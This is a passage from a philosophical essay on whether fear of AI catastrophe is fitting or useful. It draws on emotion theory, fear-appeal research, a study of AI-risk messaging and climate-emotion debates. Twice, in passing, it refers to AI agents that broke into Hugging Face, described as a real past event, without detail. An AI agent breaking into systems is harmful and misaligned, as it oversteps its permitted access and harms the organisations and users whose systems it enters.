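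Virtue might instead make up for the loss. Kurth thinks that moral concern is an important virtue, and that in creatures like us it consists partly of emotions such as anxiety. Fritz replies with a variation on the surgery case. While you wait for news, someone injects you with a drug that temporarily removes all anxiety. You don't become a worse person, because you still care about the patient as much as before. Kurth answers such cases by saying that people who lost their anxiety altogether might no longer be capable of full moral concern. That may be right, but it supports having some anxiety, not all the anxiety that fits. A danger can merit anxiety even when a virtuous person sensibly gives their limited attention to something else. Fritz adds that even if every fitting anxiety did make people more virtuous, virtue would have to be extraordinarily good for them to outweigh a lifetime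 of distress.

Fritz's argument is convincing about anxieties taken together, but it leaves open whether any particular anxiety is worth having. Prudence also concerns only the person's own good. A fear that makes someone miserable may still do a lot of good for other people, which would be a moral reason to put up with it. The fear could easily succeed on one count and fail on the other, though the student thought it had failed on both.

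### The evaluator and the librarian

Suppose a woman who tests AI models for dangerous abilities gets results that look clean, but she feels uneasy and rereads the logs before signing off. Her anxiety is most useful here because there is something to find and she is in a position to find it. The same feeling at three in the morning, when the logs are at the office, does no good and may do harm, because a tired evaluator misses things. Anxiety could also distort her estimates. One commenter on the student's post pointed out that people who give advice for a living depend on accurate probabilities, so they have less freedom than others to adjust their feelings to motivate themselves.

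The librarian in Lisbon has less to do. Some anxiety may help her get around to the few decisions that are hers to make, which might take her twenty hours in all. If worry then keeps her awake an extra hour every night for a year, she loses 365 hours of sleep with almost no further benefit.

The value of the fear depends on what the person would have done without it, so it doesn't follow that people who work on AI safety should be afraid and everyone else should relax. An evaluator who would have reread the logs anyway gains little from her unease, just as the student gained little from feeling what they already acted on. A librarian who has avoided the subject for years might gain a lot from one night of fear.

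### Does fear make people act?

Jonas and Thunberg both assumed that frightened people do more. Psychologists have tested this mainly with *fear appeals*, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation, such as to stop smoking or wear a bicycle helmet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In every study, one group received a message that depicted more fear, while a comparison group received a milder message or nothing. The researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behavior.

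On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if the message had no effect. The messages worked better when they stressed how serious the harm was and how likely it was to happen to the reader, and when they recommended something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated. They also worked better with an *efficacy statement*, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will help. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

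In PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". She also said that the effect is small and that nobody should regard fear appeals as a panacea. Her description of the effect as small fits the team's result better. Under the formula they used to convert odds into effect sizes, their effect size of 0.29 means that a fear appeal raises the odds of change by about 70%. If 10% of people would have changed anyway, about 16% would change after a fear appeal.

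These results concern frightening messages more than fear itself. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were, mostly to check that the message had worked as intended. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), also found that strong fear appeals persuade people better than weak ones, and that behavior changes most when a message combines strong fear with a recommendation that people believe will work. But it reports that fear can also lead people to avoid the subject or resist the message, managing their fear without addressing the danger.

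Newer work hasn't ended the argument. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some researchers still believe fear appeals work only in very rare cases. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024, and found generally favorable effects on attitudes, intentions and willingness to look for information. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in vaccination rates between a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

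It is also hard to write an honest efficacy statement for an appeal to fear of AI. A smoker can quit, and quitting will protect his lungs. An international halt to the most advanced AI development might protect the librarian, but she can't bring one about, and a letter to a legislator will probably change nothing. Fear may still prompt her to do something once, such as sign a petition. The evidence gives less reason to expect fear to keep someone doing research for ten years, because such work is closer to repeated behaviors like exercise, which fear appeals influence less.

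The most direct evidence about AI comes from Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article on how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by getting out of control. One version focused on the risks, another on promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control. Readers of the frightening version rated the risk highest. Among them, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low".

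Fear had less of an advantage on policy. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no statistically significant differences between them. Fear predicted support, but so did thinking that regulation would work, and readers found the frightening article less credible. The frightening article was the most effective at increasing support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and feeling hopeful made people less supportive of one. Readers of the frightening article or the hopeful one were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or bring up the subject with someone in the next six months.

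Roniger asked people how they felt after reading, a measure that most fear-appeal studies don't use to explain their results. But Roniger also wrote the articles, acknowledges that they differ in more than emotional tone, and calls some of the findings exploratory. Nobody checked six months later whether participants had done what they said they would, and supporting a pause in a survey is much easier than campaigning for one. The results are therefore compatible with the doubts in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which argues that talking to the public about extinction won't build the civil society movement that AI safety needs.

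Another experiment shows that concern may have little to do with the size of a danger. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This is useful to campaigners, but a vivid story about one victim isn't evidence that many more people will be harmed.

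### When the fear wears off

Na'aman's account suggests that a long-standing fear of AI can fittingly fade even when the estimate of the danger hasn't changed. He calls emotions that fittingly fade in this way "rationally self-consuming". Time alone doesn't make the fading fitting, because a guilty person first has to think through what he did, and a grieving person has to absorb the loss.

Moller (2025), in *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, thinks that emotions fade because they have to reset to keep working, which has nothing to do with whether they still fit. An alarm still ringing from one burglary can't warn of a second. Similarly, someone who became furious with her parents at ten and stayed that furious couldn't register any later wrong. Soldiers new to the trenches jump at every bang, but later they stop reacting, though the shells are as deadly as before. On this view the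 soldiers are better off calm, but their calm doesn't fit the danger, and Moller calls it a kind of emotional blindness.

Suppose a researcher in 2016 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She was frightened for several months, changed careers because of her fear, and gradually became calm while keeping the same estimate. On an account like Na'aman's, her calm may fit the danger, because her fear led her to examine it and respond to it. A friend who was just as frightened and calmed down equally fast, but did nothing, can't defend being calm on the same grounds. Moller would say that both are now less afraid than the danger merits, but that calming down at least leaves them able to notice when something new goes wrong.

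Moller objects that the other view can't explain why it is fitting for grief to subside after about three months rather than two hours or ten years. Three months sounds reasonable only because that is roughly how long people take. He also objects that emotions come back. A new father's joy returns to normal after a few weeks. Months later he is miserable because a journal has rejected his article, until he sees the baby and is overjoyed again. If his earlier joy had used up the reasons for it, the second joy would be a mistake, which is absurd. In the same way, the researcher might read her daughter's school essay about what she wants to be at forty and feel all the fear of 2016 again, with no new evidence. It would be strange to tell her that this fear doesn't fit because she has already felt it once.

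The objection about returning emotions works only if fading is required. In the passage Moller quotes, Na'aman says an emotion's persistence "might itself render its dissipation fitting", which doesn't imply that it would be wrong for the emotion to return. Time could make mild fear fitting without making strong fear unfitting. The objection about timing is harder to answer. For fear in particular, Moller seems closer to the truth, since the soldier's calm depends on how long he has been in the trench, not on how many shells are falling.

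Unlike a death, the danger from AI has also changed over time. The researcher may have finished being afraid of the systems of 2016, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't exist then. If her estimate is still 10% by 2100, that probability is now spread over ten fewer years. Moller suggests that some emotions respond more to whether things are getting better or worse than to how good or bad they are. If fear works like that, she may learn from a jolt of fear after a news story that something has changed, but she can learn very little from her calm between stories about how much danger there is.

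### Enjoying the heat

Climate change gives people more practice at distinguishing whether a feeling fits from whether it helps. Mosquera and Jylhä's *How to Feel About Climate Change?* describes a dilemma now common in countries with mild weather. People don't know whether to enjoy an unusually hot day, because it is pleasant but also a sign of something terrible. Newspapers in Sweden, Finland and Britain have run headlines asking whether readers should feel pleasure, shame or terror.

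The Institute for Futures Studies' *Shame or hope?* quotes Mosquera as saying that both enjoyment and worry can be rational because they are directed at different aspects of climate change. The warmth merits pleasure even though the warming merits anxiety, so neither feeling shows that the other is a mistake. Similarly, a man whose AI system has just identified his mother's illness can be delighted by how capable it is and also frightened by what a more capable one might do.

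Whether each feeling fits is a separate question from whether it is worth having. A woman at the beach who has already sold her car and joined a climate campaign gains nothing from worrying during her swim, even if the worry fits. For a woman who has never thought about the climate, an afternoon of worry could lead to something useful. Pleasure in the warmth fits in both cases, but it does some harm if it persuades the second woman that warming is nothing to worry about.

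Hope may be the reverse case. Mosquera and Jylhä suggest that it might not be fully fitting in the face of climate change, but that it suits human psychology and may help people to act. Whether hope fits probably depends on what the word includes. It is fitting to hope to avoid the worst as long as the outcome is open, but confidence that everything will turn out well needs more evidence, so it can be encouraging without being fitting. Roniger's results are also a reason for caution about hope's usefulness, since hopeful readers were less keen to pause AI.

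People who argue about each other's feelings can easily lose track of what the feelings are about. After Thunberg spoke of her fear, Donald Trump told her to "chill", and Vladimir Putin said that adults should protect teenagers from extreme emotions. Mosquera and Jylhä think such remarks may have been a way to change the subject from political inaction to Thunberg's state of mind. Putin's point might be good advice about raising teenagers, but it isn't evidence about the climate. Jylhä also warns, according to the Institute for Futures Studies, that people who disagree about how to feel may come to distrust one another's motives and stop working together. Two colleagues at an AI company could agree on every safety measure and still fall out because one thinks the other isn't frightened enough.

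### Two mistakes

The librarian's brother might tell her that worrying about AI is irrational because it does no good. He may be right that it does no good, and if she is losing sleep, she should probably listen to him. But he has given her no reason to think the danger is smaller than she thought. If she decides that her worry was irrational and so there was nothing to worry about, she might drop the few precautions that made sense.

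People who take the danger seriously are more likely to make the opposite mistake and think they have to feel a fear because it fits. The student noticed that some effective altruist and rationalist circles expect people to be in touch with their emotions, and that those who decline lose a little status. The student suspected that being in touch with their emotions is very good for some people but harms others, who do better with some detachment.

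Even if fit makes demands on people, those demands compete with others. Fritz, who thinks the demands are real, doesn't conclude that people should be more anxious. He mentions Barry Maguire and Jack Woods's proposal that standards of this kind have no real authority over what anyone should do, so prudence always takes priority when they conflict with it. Other philosophers weigh fit against prudence. In *Oppressive Fear*, Emerick lists six considerations that bear on whether to keep an emotion, including its fit, what it motivates, what it helps a person understand, and how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Any of the six may matter most in a given case.

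So someone can try to let go of a fear without thinking it was mistaken. Emerick points out that nobody can switch an emotion off, but people have some control over what they read, whom they spend time with and what they think about, even at three in the morning. Emerick adds that they have no duty to stop thinking about something when they really can't. The librarian could stop reading about AI after dinner. The evaluator could write her worries in a note and leave it for the next day, when she can check the logs.

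When people let their fear fade, their estimate of the danger may fade with it. Fritz's reader puts the atrocities out of her mind but still knows that they happened. A probability is harder to hold on to, because few people have written theirs down and they can lower it a little whenever it is inconvenient. Anyone who decides to feel less fear could record her estimate and her reasons for it, and review them twice a year, or sooner if something like the Hugging Face break-in happens. If her estimate has fallen and she can't say why, she has let it fade along with the fear. If she keeps putting off the review, a little more fear might help her.
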